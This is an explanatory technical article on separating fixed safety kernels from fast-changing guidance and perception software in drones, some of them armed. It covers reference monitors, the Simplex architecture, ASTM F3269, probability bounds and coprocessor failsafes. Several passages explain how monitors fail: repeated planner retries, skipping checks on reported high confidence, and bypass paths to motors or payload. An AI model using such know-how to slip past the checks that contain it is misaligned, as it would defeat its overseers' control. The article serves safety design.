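# Separating fixed safety limits from fast-changing guidance and perception software in drones

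## The idea of a safety kernel and its place in a drone

A safety kernel is a small component that enforces a few limits on what a machine may do, whatever commands its other software sends. Engineers check it as thoroughly as they can and then change it as rarely as possible. The idea comes from computer security in the early 1970s, and engineers have since proposed it for surgical devices, nuclear reactors, traffic lights and weapons. In a drone, the limits might be that the payload cannot arm close to the launch point, or that the flight ends if the aircraft leaves a set area. Developers could then rewrite the guidance and perception software as often as they like without having to recheck those limits. Whether this works depends a good deal on how the builder lays out the drone's computers.

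### The computers in a drone

The flight controller of a small multirotor drone is a circuit board with a microcontroller, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Its firmware reads the sensors hundreds of times a second or more and sets the speed of each motor to keep the drone level. ArduPilot and PX4 are the best-known open-source firmwares of this kind. A satellite receiver supplies the drone's position, and a radio carries the operator's commands.

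Drones that do more than follow a pilot's stick often also have a companion computer, a second, more powerful board that runs the cameras, perception software and guidance. It sends the flight controller commands such as a point to fly to or a velocity to hold. An armed drone also has a payload and an arming device, which sits between the payload and the other electronics and keeps the payload inert until certain conditions are met.

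These parts change at different rates. Developers can replace an object-detection model on the companion computer as soon as they have trained a better one. The flight controller's stabilisation code changes more slowly, but its parameters (stored settings that alter how firmware behaves without altering its code) are easy to edit. The arming device may keep the same design for as long as the drone stays in production. The mission software is the fast-changing guidance, navigation and perception code, including learned models. The partition is the boundary that keeps the mission software from altering or blocking the safety kernel.

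The war in Ukraine has made drone software change faster, partly because of jamming. When Russian units jam a control frequency, or satellite navigation along a stretch of the front, Ukrainian developers respond with new radio settings and with software that navigates from camera images. New targets and new camouflage require new training data. Terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight after the operator has marked a target, became attractive because the radio link often fails at that point, when the drone is low and close to a jammer. Public accounts usually put the cycle of measure and countermeasure at weeks or months, though few include release records that an outsider could check. Most of these changes affect the companion computer, and some reach the flight controller. The basic argument for a partition is that none of them is a reason to change the distance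 at which a payload may arm.

### From the reference monitor to the safety kernel

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) identified the main threat as a user who deliberately writes a program to get past the controls. The operating systems of the time were a poor defence because they had 100,000 instructions or more, and so much of that code had unrestricted access to memory that a mistake almost anywhere could expose the whole machine. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate a program of that size, and the open-source firmware of a modern flight controller is larger.

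His remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a record of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test.

"Tamper-proof" meant that nobody could alter the mechanism, either by program or by hand. A drone fails this condition if an ordinary update to the companion computer can overwrite the kernel. "Always invoked" meant that every program went through the check, and Anderson explicitly included the operating system. In a drone, every command to the motors or the payload must pass through the kernel. Anderson's size requirement was strict, because the mechanism had to be "capable of being proved to be correct."

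He also expected the authorisations to change frequently, but not the mechanism that enforced them. Similarly, a drone's permitted area may differ on every mission, while the code that compares its position with the boundary can stay the same for years. The boundary needs protection as well as the code, because anyone who can edit it can defeat the limit without touching the code. Anderson found this flaw in a commercial computer, the Burroughs 6700, which left some of its descriptors (the entries that control what a program can reach) open to user programs. A geofence has the same flaw if its coordinates are ordinary parameters that the companion computer can change.

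Security kernels protect information, and by 1983 Nancy Leveson and three colleagues had considered a kernel for safety. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) lists this among several such proposals. Leveson later explained the reasoning behind this work in *Building Safe Software* (1986). Designers of critical systems wanted reliability on the order of one failure in a thousand years, which software engineers could neither guarantee nor measure. Most failures, however, do little harm. She therefore divided a program's incorrect results into safe and unsafe ones, and proposed verifying only that the program never produces an unsafe one. Such requirements, which state what the system must not do, are often easier to write down than requirements for complete correctness. In the few proofs that researchers had carried out, they also seemed to take much less work to verify.

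Leveson warned that most accidents originate at the interfaces between subsystems, so an engineer can learn only a limited amount by examining the software in isolation. In a drone, the wiring between an arming device and a flight controller deserves as much scrutiny as the code on either side of it.

The idea soon reached weapons engineering. Brown (1989), in *Software Systems Safety Design Guidelines and Recommendations*, a report for the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, defined a safety kernel as an independent program that monitors the system, prevents it from entering an unsafe state and returns it to a known safe one. The kernel could run in the background or on its own computer, and Brown wanted it in read-only memory. Under his guidelines, software may not store "safe" and "armed" as 0 and 1. It must use patterns of at least four bits, such as 0110 and 1001, chosen so that an error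 in one or two bits cannot turn the safe pattern into the armed one. Brown cautioned that following the guidelines does not ensure that the finished system is safe.

Rushby (1989) concluded in *Kernels for Safety?* that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", meaning wrong things that a system does, as opposed to right things that it fails to do. Rushby's kernel enforces its rules regardless of what the application does, but engineers have also used the word "kernel" for weaker designs. Knight and Wika (1994) noted in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* that most other safety kernels offered services that kept the system safe only if the application used them properly. A geofence function that the mission software may call or skip is a kernel only in this weaker sense.

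### Which limits a kernel can enforce

Ammann built a kernel for traffic lights on Rushby's model and set out two conditions that it has to meet. One is that every variable in the safety rule must be under the kernel's control. The other is that nothing outside the kernel can make the rule false. Write *P* for the rule and *op* for the set of all operations that any part of the system can carry out, inside or outside the kernel. The kernel enforces *P* if

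*P*(α) is true for every sequence α in *op*\*,

where *op*\* is the set of all sequences of those operations. The formula covers every possible sequence, including the ones that next month's software will produce, and this is the formal reason why a kernel can outlast updates. Nobody has to predict what a new perception model will do. Designers of security kernels, Ammann notes, go as far as to assume that an adversary wrote all the remaining software. But the guarantee holds only for the operations in *op*. If an update comes with a new cable from the companion computer to the payload, it adds an operation that the proof never considered.

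The rule "Do not arm before a set time and distance" suits this scheme well. It requires *t* ≥ *T* and *d* ≥ *D* at the moment of arming, where *T* is the minimum time since launch and *D* is the minimum distance. To enforce it, the kernel needs a clock, a way to detect the launch and some measure of distance. If the kernel has its own source for each of these, an error elsewhere in the drone cannot cause it to break the rule. If it takes the distance from the companion computer, it cannot guarantee the distance condition, however good the kernel's code is. Because the rule applies only at the moment of arming, it does not stop an armed drone from turning round and flying back to its operator, and preventing that requires another rule.

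To apply the limit "Do not leave this area", the kernel needs only a position, a speed and a stored boundary, but its control here is less complete. Although it can cut or redirect the motors, it cannot prevent a gust of wind or the jamming of the satellite signal on which the position depends. It therefore has to act some way short of the boundary and needs a rule for what to do when the position is in doubt.

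Many real safety limits seem to be this simple. Knight and Wika identified 42 safety rules for an experimental neurosurgical device that uses magnetic fields to pull a small magnet through the brain, and 43 for a research reactor at the University of Virginia. Most of the examples they give are short comparisons with a number. For example, if the magnet moves faster than 2.0 millimetres a second, the coil currents must go to zero, and nobody may withdraw the reactor's control rods faster than 1.5 millimetres a second. They sorted the rules into categories and planned to have their prototype kernel enforce only about half of the categories, the ones closest to the devices, because enforcing the rest would have brought less benefit and made the kernel harder to assure.

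One of the surgical rules requires the currents to go to zero if the vision system cannot locate the magnet while it is moving. A drone could have a similar rule that withholds arming whenever the tracker loses its target. This is a sound but limited use of untrusted software. A false report of a lost target only causes a missed opportunity, but the rule does not catch a false report that the target is still in view.

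*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave a general theory of mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and security kernels belong to this class. Such a mechanism has no information about the future, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. Let Γ be the set of runs that the rule allows, and let σ[..*i*] be the first *i* steps of a run σ. If σ is not in Γ, there must be some *i* such that σ[..*i*] followed by τ is also outside Γ, for every continuation τ. Computer scientists call a rule of this form a safety property, meaning that no "bad thing" ever happens. Schneider showed that mechanisms of this class can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

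A ban on arming too early is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not one, because a drone that is still flying may yet arrive, so there is no step at which a monitor could detect a violation. Adding a deadline turns this kind of requirement into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than a set maximum" is, because the violation is definite as soon as the maximum has passed. A monitor that can only halt a program can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, a kernel in a drone can check that the companion computer has sent a valid message within the last second, but it cannot make the computer send one. If no message arrives, the kernel can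 pass control to a simple, trusted fallback such as landing, which is the principle of what control engineers call the Simplex architecture.

"Strike only a tank" is harder for a kernel to enforce. Schneider's theorem does not exclude the rule, because "never strike anything that is not a tank" has the form of a safety property. But the rule fails Ammann's condition about variables, because a clock or a pressure sensor cannot measure whether the object ahead is a tank. The drone relies on a camera and a learned model for that judgement, and both are part of the mission software. If the kernel accepts the model's answer, it is only as reliable as the model. Putting the model inside the kernel would mean that the kernel is no longer small and needs an update whenever the enemy changes camouflage.

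A designer can substitute a cruder rule, such as allowing the payload to arm only inside a certain area and between certain times. This protects many things that are not tanks, but it doesn't protect a tractor inside the area, and it blocks attacks on tanks outside it. Schneider describes the general problem that a stricter rule also forbids runs that would have done no harm, and the strictest rule forbids every run. In a drone, interventions when there is no danger are nuisance trips, and they give developers a motive to weaken or bypass the kernel.

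Where the kernel sits affects which faults it can catch, as Ammann's traffic-light example shows. The lights already have a separate hardware unit that forces them into a safe state if it detects conflicting signals or too short a change. Because the unit has to suit every junction, it only checks that a change lasts at least 2.6 seconds. If a traffic engineer has specified six seconds for a particular junction and faulty software allows five, the hardware unit misses the error, but a kernel inside the controller can catch it because it has access to the junction's own settings. If a short circuit lights two conflicting greens, the controller's commands may all be correct, and only the hardware unit detects the fault. Ammann wanted both the kernel and the hardware unit. In a drone, a limit inside the flight controller's firmware has access to richer data but shares the firmware's faults and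 updates. A separate device that controls arming or ends the flight has less data but is harder for a software update to reach.

Anderson was free to set his three conditions because nobody had yet built the system they applied to. Drone makers start from existing boards, firmware and cables, and they work under pressure to ship the next version. Which of the three conditions hold in real drones, and for how long, remains an open question.

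## When a fixed limit stays valid while the software behind it changes

To keep a moving drone inside an area, the kernel needs a safe way to stop or turn it in time, as well as the ability to refuse commands. Control engineers worked out a design for this in the 1990s because they also had software they needed to keep changing.

### The Simplex architecture

The design is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs, and demonstrated it on a type of machine that chip makers use to deposit thin films. Lui Sha, one of those colleagues, took the idea further in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). In a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system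 keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

One of these algorithms is the capable but unverified controller, which in a drone is the mission software. The other is the fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified for a known range of conditions. A monitor compares the machine's position, speed and other state with the limits, and a switch connects either the mission software or the fallback to the motors. The monitor, switch and fallback make up the safety kernel.

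Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied the design to a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its planned path along a sidewalk. Their switching rule would work in much the same way on a drone. In every control cycle, the mission software proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the state *x′* that the machine would reach by the end of the cycle if it carried the command out. The monitor then checks whether *x′* belongs to *S*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine stable and within its limits. The command reaches the motors only if

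*x′* ∈ *S* and *t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T*,

where *t* is the current time, *t*₀ is the time at which the fallback last took over, and *T* is the dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback then stays in control. Otherwise the motors follow the fallback. The dwell time is necessary because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when each of them is stable by itself.

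Predicting one cycle ahead is enough if *S* is correct. Suppose the drone starts in *S*. If the monitor passes a command, the drone is still in *S* at the end of the cycle. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback takes over from a state in *S*, and engineers choose *S* so that the fallback keeps the drone inside it. The drone therefore stays in *S* under any sequence of commands, however the mission software chose them. This argument supports the claim in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such designs by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), that engineers need not repeat the safety verification after changing the main controller. The verification also gets no harder as that controller grows more complex.

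Finding *S* is most of the work. Jäger and colleagues point out that the fallback's guarantees depend on assumptions, and that the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the mission software drives the machine into a state where those assumptions no longer hold. A landing controller whose equations are accurate only at small tilt angles may be unable to right a drone that is already on its side. With such a controller, the monitor would have to limit tilt as well as position, even when the drone is in the middle of the permitted area.

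### Why the switch has to come early

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but it is certain to. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies the rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the available controls can keep satisfying it indefinitely. A kernel that checks only the constraint set will detect many violations too late to prevent them.

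For motion in a straight line the safe set has a simple formula. Let *d* be the distance to the boundary, *v* the speed towards it and *a* the strongest braking that the fallback can apply. The drone can stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. A real kernel also loses some time *τ* between the sensor reading and the start of braking, during which the drone covers a further distance *vτ*. The latest point at which the kernel can switch is therefore

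*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose a multirotor can brake at 5 metres per second squared, with a total delay of half a second. At 20 metres a second, it travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, so the kernel must switch 50 metres before the boundary. At 30 metres a second, it must switch 105 metres before.

Suppose the kernel stores a fixed margin of 50 metres because the drone never flew faster than 20 metres a second. A later version of the mission software raises the top speed to 30. The boundary and the kernel are unchanged, but the drone would now overshoot the boundary by 55 metres. The kernel can prevent this by calculating the margin from the measured speed, or by enforcing 20 metres a second as a limit of its own. The kernel has to measure or enforce every property of the mission software that the safety argument relies on.

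What counts as a recovery depends on the aircraft. A multirotor's fallback can be to stop and hover. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its fallback should aim for a circle it can fly safely for as long as necessary. The kernel must then switch to the fallback while the drone still has room to turn.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, or have the kernel simulate the fallback in every cycle and check that the simulated path ends somewhere safe. A stored formula needs little computing power, but for complicated aircraft it may be impossible to find or may exclude many safe states. Simulation works better with complicated dynamics and changing surroundings, but it needs a faster processor, and longer simulations are more sensitive to noise. For a kernel on a small microcontroller with one flat boundary, the formula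 is probably the better choice, partly because people can check it by hand.

If the kernel returns control as soon as the drone is inside the threshold, and the mission software immediately steers toward the boundary again, control can alternate between the mission software and the fallback many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call a kernel "latched" if it keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed time or a decision by a human operator. Latching prevents the alternation, but in a nuisance trip, a drone that was in no danger loses its guidance for longer.

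### Runtime assurance and the ASTM practice

Simplex belongs to a family of designs that engineers now call "runtime assurance". Some of these designs use a filter instead of a separate fallback. The filter changes the mission software's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine in the safe set. At the boundary of its area, a drone with such a filter could fly along the edge, whereas a simple Simplex kernel might stop it. The filter interferes less, but it adds complexity and generally needs more computation, which are both drawbacks in a component that has to stay small.

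The aviation industry has turned runtime assurance into a published practice, written mainly for drones. F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, applies to any function not developed to the usual aerospace standards, including learned models and off-the-shelf parts without available source code. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, trace runtime assurance back to Seto and Sha.

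F3269 distinguishes between two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", is the limit of what is acceptable. If the aircraft crosses it, the safety system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, at which the fallback takes over. Designers have to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, so that the gap between the boundaries is wide enough. They should also keep the rate of false alarms acceptable, which moves the threshold closer to the outer boundary.

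The practice also includes an input manager, which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor or the fallback may use it. Some checks are trivial, such as rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. Others compare independent measurements. For example, the input manager could reject a satellite-navigation position that jumps 300 metres in a second if the accelerometers registered no such movement. A false satellite signal that shifted the position slowly would be much harder to catch this way.

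Another requirement is that designers work out the system's coverage:

*D* = *D*F ∩ *D*M.

Here *D*F is the set of conditions in which at least one fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and *D*M is the set in which at least one monitor can detect that something is going wrong. The guarantee holds only where the sets overlap, and ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system operates only there. For a geofence that relies on satellite navigation alone, a jammed area lies outside *D*M. A civil operator can avoid such areas, but in Ukraine a drone may spend much of its flight in them, so the guarantee would not apply when the operator most needs the geofence.

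F3269 lists fast updates to the unverified function among its benefits, even after the aircraft is first approved. The 2021 edition aims to minimise the resulting changes to the approval, but it does not promise to avoid recertification. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the fallback must have the level of assurance that the function they protect against would otherwise need. If a guidance failure could kill someone, these parts have to meet the strictest standard, so the approach saves work only if they are much simpler than the guidance software. F3269's appendices include a German Aerospace Center design for a cargo drone that ends the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence. NASA's Safeguard device also enforces geofences independently, on small drones.

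ASTM also says designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. A drone whose mission software keeps reaching the limits will spend its time in the fallback and achieve little.

### When the guarantee survives any replacement

Modern planning software on a drone may generate many candidate manoeuvres and try another whenever the kernel rejects one, and the kernel has only noisy sensors. The usual analysis of Simplex instead assumes that the mission software proposes one command per cycle and that the monitor has the machine's true state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out what a kernel needs under the more realistic conditions. The paper is a preprint of September 2026, still marked as a draft, and contains proofs but no experiments. The main proofs are only a few lines long, so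 they are easier to check than most.

An action is viable if carrying it out respects the limit and leaves the fallback able to recover. The set of viable actions, *V*(*x*), depends on the drone's true state *x*. Before each decision, the kernel issues a certified set *Â* of actions that it will admit. The mission software may pick any action in *Â*, and if it proposes anything else, the fallback takes over. The kernel makes an error whenever *Â* contains any action that is not in *V*(*x*), whether or not the mission software picks that action.

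Wan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all possible mission software, the probability of carrying out a non-viable action equals the probability that the kernel's set *Â* contains one. If the drone carries out a non-viable action that the mission software proposed, the action must have been in *Â*, so the kernel had already made an error. Conversely, if *Â* contains a non-viable action, some conceivable mission software would pick it. A guarantee for all future versions of the software therefore has to cover every action in *Â* at once.

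Over a complete flight, the result takes the form of a bound:

P(the drone breaks the limit) ≤ Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

The terms on the right stand for different ways in which the kernel's side of the partition can fail:

- Γ is the probability that, at any time in the flight, the true state lies outside the range of states that the kernel considers possible.
- *ε*ₜ is the probability that, in step *t*, the kernel admits an action that is not viable for every state in that range. The bound adds this up over all the steps.
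- *η* is the probability that the engineers' case for the fallback, which they made at design time, turns out to be wrong.

No term in the bound depends on the mission software. The bound holds even if an adversary writes the software, gives it access to the drone's true position and the kernel's certified set, and replaces it mid-flight. A bad update can make the mission fail, because the kernel will keep rejecting its proposals, but it cannot raise the bound. This result requires that the mission software can reach the motors and payload only through the kernel, and that the fallback is sound.

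The sum over *ε*ₜ grows with the length of the flight. Suppose the kernel makes ten decisions a second and each calculation has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. A ten-minute flight has 6,000 decisions, so the sum is 0.06. If Γ and *η* are 0.001 each, almost all of the permitted risk comes from the kernel's own calculation. Wan and colleagues recommend a kernel that uses a fixed calculation with no random element, such as the braking formula above, and admits only actions it has shown to be viable for every state in the range. Every *ε*ₜ is then zero, and the bound drops to 0.002.

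Engineers can easily underestimate the range Γ. If a kernel keeps a separate 95% interval for each of 13 quantities and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct at once only 51% of the time. Γ also has to remain valid whatever the mission software does. Engineers might calibrate the position error on recorded flights, but if next month's version flies lower and turns harder, the old recordings may not represent the new errors. The update can then weaken the guarantee without changing or bypassing the kernel.

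### Retries, shortcuts and bypasses

Many systems check proposals one at a time, for example with a learned model that scores each planned manoeuvre. Suppose that such a check wrongly admits an unsafe manoeuvre 5% of the time, and that the planner keeps submitting new manoeuvres until one passes. If all of them are unsafe and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

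1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty. The planner needs no bad intent for this, since trying again after a rejection is a normal way to plan. But an update that raises the number of candidates from ten to fifty more than doubles the risk, although the check is exactly as accurate as before.

The risk from repeated tries depends on how much their errors overlap. Ten tries give a risk of 50% if the errors never overlap, but are no riskier than one if the errors coincide completely, as when one wrong position estimate affects every candidate in the same way. A geofence that tests every candidate velocity against the same position estimate has nearly coinciding errors within a single cycle, but is less safe over several cycles. A drone just outside its area could repeatedly request permission to arm until a random position error places it inside. Satellite position errors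 change slowly, so fifty requests in five seconds are far from fifty independent tries, but the risk still rises with time. Γ accounts for this if engineers calculate it for the whole flight instead of for a single reading.

A stricter check on each candidate also helps if the number of tries is capped. With at most fifty tries, an error rate of 0.1% per candidate keeps the chance of at least one error at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The kernel would have to enforce the cap, because the next update to the planner could remove a cap placed there.

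Wan and colleagues also describe how a designer who wants fewer nuisance trips can destroy the guarantee by letting the kernel skip its check whenever the mission software reports high confidence. The kernel would then never check a version that always reports the highest confidence. Such a version need not be malicious, since learned models can report high confidence in wrong answers about images unlike their training data. The kernel can, however, safely certify a set of actions and then remove any that the mission software rejects, because this only makes the set smaller. The rule that withholds arming when the tracker loses its target is safe for the same reason.

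If the mission software can bypass the kernel and write directly to the motors or the payload with probability *p*, and a fraction *q* of its actions would then be unsafe, the risk is at least *pq*, however good the kernel is. With a bypass open 2% of the time and half of the actions unsafe, the risk is at least 1%. Nothing limits *q*, since the kernel's guarantee is supposed to hold for any mission software, so the partition's designers can control only *p*. Strictly, this is a bound on the probability of carrying out a non-viable action, although Wan and colleagues state it as a bound on the probability of breaking the limit. As they say elsewhere in the paper, such an action may lack a safety certificate without leading to a violation.

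### When the kernel cannot tell two situations apart

All this assumes that a kernel with a small error rate exists. The other main theorem in the paper shows that sometimes it cannot. Take a drone whose payload may arm only inside a set area. Jamming has blocked its satellite receiver, and the remaining sensors leave it unclear whether the drone is just inside the area or just outside. Arming is permissible in one case and forbidden in the other. Wan and colleagues prove that

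*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

In this example, *α* is the highest probability that the kernel certifies something it should not, such as arming, when the drone is outside. *β* is the lost usefulness, the highest probability that the kernel refuses to arm when the drone is inside. *δ* measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two cases. It is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of readings. It is 0 when the sensors give the same readings equally often in both cases, and 1 when the readings always show which case the drone is in.

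Suppose *δ* is 0.1, meaning that no set of readings differs in probability by more than 10 percentage points between the inside and outside cases. If the military user wants the payload to arm in 95% of the cases where the drone is inside the area, *β* is 0.05 and *α* is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85. The kernel must therefore permit arming with at least 85% probability when the drone is outside. If the designer instead wants that risk to be at most 1%, the payload will arm in no more than 11% of the legitimate cases. Meeting both requirements would need a *δ* of at least 0.94.

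A better algorithm cannot raise the ceiling on *δ*, because the theorem applies to every rule that uses the same readings. More readings may raise it. In the paper's example with Gaussian noise, the ceiling rises with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred readings raise it tenfold at most. But if the sensors respond identically in both cases, the ceiling stays at zero however long the drone waits. A better camera model can raise *δ* only if the images contain the missing information. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that perception alone cannot eliminate the uncertainty in open environments. Their research agenda for learned components in vehicles and drones, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, calls for perception components to report "unknown" explicitly when their assumptions fail.

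A designer can still keep such a drone safe, because the theorem only rules out settling the question in flight from inadequate readings. Sometimes the designer can exclude one of the cases in advance. For example, if the drone takes off 10 kilometres from the nearest boundary and cannot exceed 20 metres a second over the ground, it cannot be outside the area during the first 500 seconds. The kernel then needs only a clock, provided the designer is confident of the launch point and the maximum speed, including the effect of wind.

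The kernel can also restrict the drone to actions that are safe in both cases. For example, the drone could fly on with its payload unarmed and look for a landmark, and the kernel would permit arming only once the position is clear. When no such action exists, a fallback has to take over, and the designer needs to choose one that does not depend on the missing information. Commercial drones commonly return to the launch point, but this is a poor fallback for a drone that has lost its position.

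Wan and colleagues note that these options are exhaustive only if the limit is hard. Some users may knowingly accept some risk, and in wartime a commander might well prefer that to a drone that won't arm in most jammed areas. The commander can still use the inequality to see how much risk they would have to accept.

### Assumptions that a real drone may not meet

The theorems assume a kernel with one gate that every command passes through. An armed drone may have an arming controller on the payload and a termination controller on the motors, each with its own sensors and rules. Wan and colleagues say that their calculation would need to be redone for several gates on separate channels. F3269 allows several safety systems on one aircraft only if their outputs are independent, but on an armed drone the effects of those outputs can interact. For example, the arming controller may correctly arm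 the payload inside the permitted area, and a moment later the termination controller may correctly cut the motors at the boundary, dropping an armed payload.

The bound also depends on the fallback's risk, a single number *η* that the paper leaves engineers to find. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot, but for a drone over a village, neither hovering until the battery is empty nor falling is obviously safe. Hobbs and colleagues treat it as a separate design requirement that an intervention must not cause other harm. For example, the system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters up before they hit the ground must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground if the navigation unit fails.

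The safe set comes from a model of how the drone moves, and if the real drone differs significantly from the model, the guarantee no longer applies. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. A damaged propeller could do this, as could a heavier battery or a new camera installed with a software update. If the added weight cuts the available braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 20 metres a second rises from 40 to 50 metres, and a kernel with the old value will switch too late. A rule that exempts software updates from a new safety review therefore needs to exclude updates that come with new hardware.

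Both Simplex and the theorem of Wan and colleagues assume that there is no bypass. Whether that is true of a particular drone depends on which processor runs the kernel, what memory that processor shares with the mission software, and which wires lead to the motors and the payload, so no calculation can establish it.

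## Separate chips, separate cores and separate memory

Builders have five main ways to separate a safety kernel from the mission software. The most expensive puts the kernel on its own microcontroller with its own power and sensors, and the cheapest keeps it in a few source files within the mission software's firmware. The cheaper methods also save weight and wiring, but the kernel and the mission software share more parts. A fault in a shared part can disable both the safety limit and the software it is supposed to contain.

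| Method | What both sides still share | A fault that crosses | An update that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate microcontroller with its own power and sensors | Airframe, radio environment, often the designers | Jamming that blocks both satellite receivers | None, unless someone connects a programming cable |
| Coprocessor between flight controller and motors | Navigation data, serial link, usually power | Wrong but well-formed motor commands | Main firmware that rewrites the coprocessor |
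| Separate core on one chip | Power, clock, usually main memory | A voltage dip or a reset of the whole chip | A system release that replaces the software on both cores |
| Hypervisor or microkernel | The whole chip and the isolating software | A bug in the isolating software | A new configuration that gives the mission software a motor port |
| Protected code path in one firmware image | Everything, including processor time | An endless loop in any driver | Every update |

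The table ranks the methods by how well they protect against faults. The order can differ for protection against accidental updates, because a separate chip that accepts new firmware from its neighbour may be easier to change by mistake than a carefully configured partition inside a single chip.

### What the two sides still have in common

When the motors suddenly draw a heavy current, the battery voltage can sag far enough to reset every processor on the same regulator. According to ArduPilot's *Archived:PX4IO Overview*, the first input/output board for the PX4 autopilot, now out of production, had its own microcontroller and a supply straight from the battery that could keep working through such dips.

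A separate board also needs its own information. ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* for version 4.3 of the aeroplane firmware includes settings for an external board that ends the flight. The flight controller switches one pin on and off ten times a second as a heartbeat and sets another high when it orders a termination itself, so that the board can tell a deliberate termination from a crashed autopilot. A board without sensors has only these two signals, and the heartbeat stays normal even when the drone is flying steadily in the wrong direction.

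Two cores on one chip can run different programs, but they usually share the same memory. If new camera software floods that memory with requests, the kernel's core has to wait. This lengthens the delay *τ* in the earlier braking formula. At 20 metres a second, an extra tenth of a second moves the latest safe switching point 2 metres further from the boundary, even though the kernel's code hasn't changed.

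A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath several operating systems and assigns memory, cores and devices to each. A microkernel does a similar job for individual programs. It contains so little of the operating system's privileged code that most drivers run outside it. Both rely on hardware that blocks forbidden memory accesses. They also have to control devices such as cameras and network ports, which can often write to memory without going through a processor core.

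In a single firmware image, memory protection can stop a stray write from altering the geofence coordinates, but it does not guarantee that the geofence check runs on time. *A New Hierarchical Software Architecture Towards Safety-Critical Aspects of a Drone System* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) explains that drivers commonly loop until a device sets a status bit. If the device fails and the bit never changes, a driver that runs with full privileges can block the whole system, including the geofence check.

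Zhu and colleagues built a drone around a Raspberry Pi 3 and the CertiKOS operating-system kernel. The version of CertiKOS for PC-type processors has a mathematical proof of correctness. On the drone's ARM processor, the proof covered memory management but not thread management, which decides which task runs when. A safety kernel that must start braking within half a second depends on thread management. The team also worked on extending the proof to the drivers for the two buses that carry the motion-sensor data.

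### The Pixhawk coprocessor

Pixhawk is the reference hardware design for PX4, and ArduPilot runs on it too. Many Pixhawk boards have an input/output coprocessor. The main processor reads the sensors, estimates the drone's position and attitude, calculates the outputs and sends them over a serial link to the coprocessor. The coprocessor then generates the electrical signals for the eight outputs labelled MAIN. For one fifth-generation board, PX4 lists a 216 MHz main processor with 512 KB of working memory and a 72 MHz coprocessor with 64 KB. Earlier versions of that board had a 24 MHz coprocessor with 8 KB, enough for little more than a simple program.

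The designers originally wanted a pilot to be able to take over a fixed-wing aircraft after a software failure. If the main processor crashes, the coprocessor connects the pilot's radio commands directly to the servos. According to ArduPilot's parameter list, the six auxiliary outputs then stop updating, so every control surface the pilot needs must be on the first eight outputs.

Nobody can fly a multirotor by radio alone, because it needs constant corrections based on its motion sensors, according to a reply in the forum thread *Ardupilot and failsafe co-procesor use*. A builder can instead store a preset value for each output, which the coprocessor applies when the main processor stops communicating. A PX4 forum reply in *Novice : Software crash handling in PX4* recommends testing this without an explosive parachute mechanism attached. The same caution would apply to a payload on one of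 those outputs, since a wrong preset could trigger it when the main processor fails.

*Failsafe in case of an FMU crash for an Airplane* describes what happened when a PX4 user deliberately killed the main processor of a fixed-wing aircraft running version 1.6. In manual mode, the pilot kept control of everything except the right aileron. The mixer file, which specifies how each command moves each control surface, was mixing airbrake commands into the ailerons, and the aileron worked once the user removed them. The same file had caused no trouble while the main processor was running, so ordinary test flights would not have revealed the fault. When the user killed the processor in stabilised mode, all the servos went to their default positions and the pilot could not regain control. The aileron fault shows that a setting on one side of a partition can disable the backup on the other unnoticed,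 although version 1.6 is old and current firmware may behave differently.

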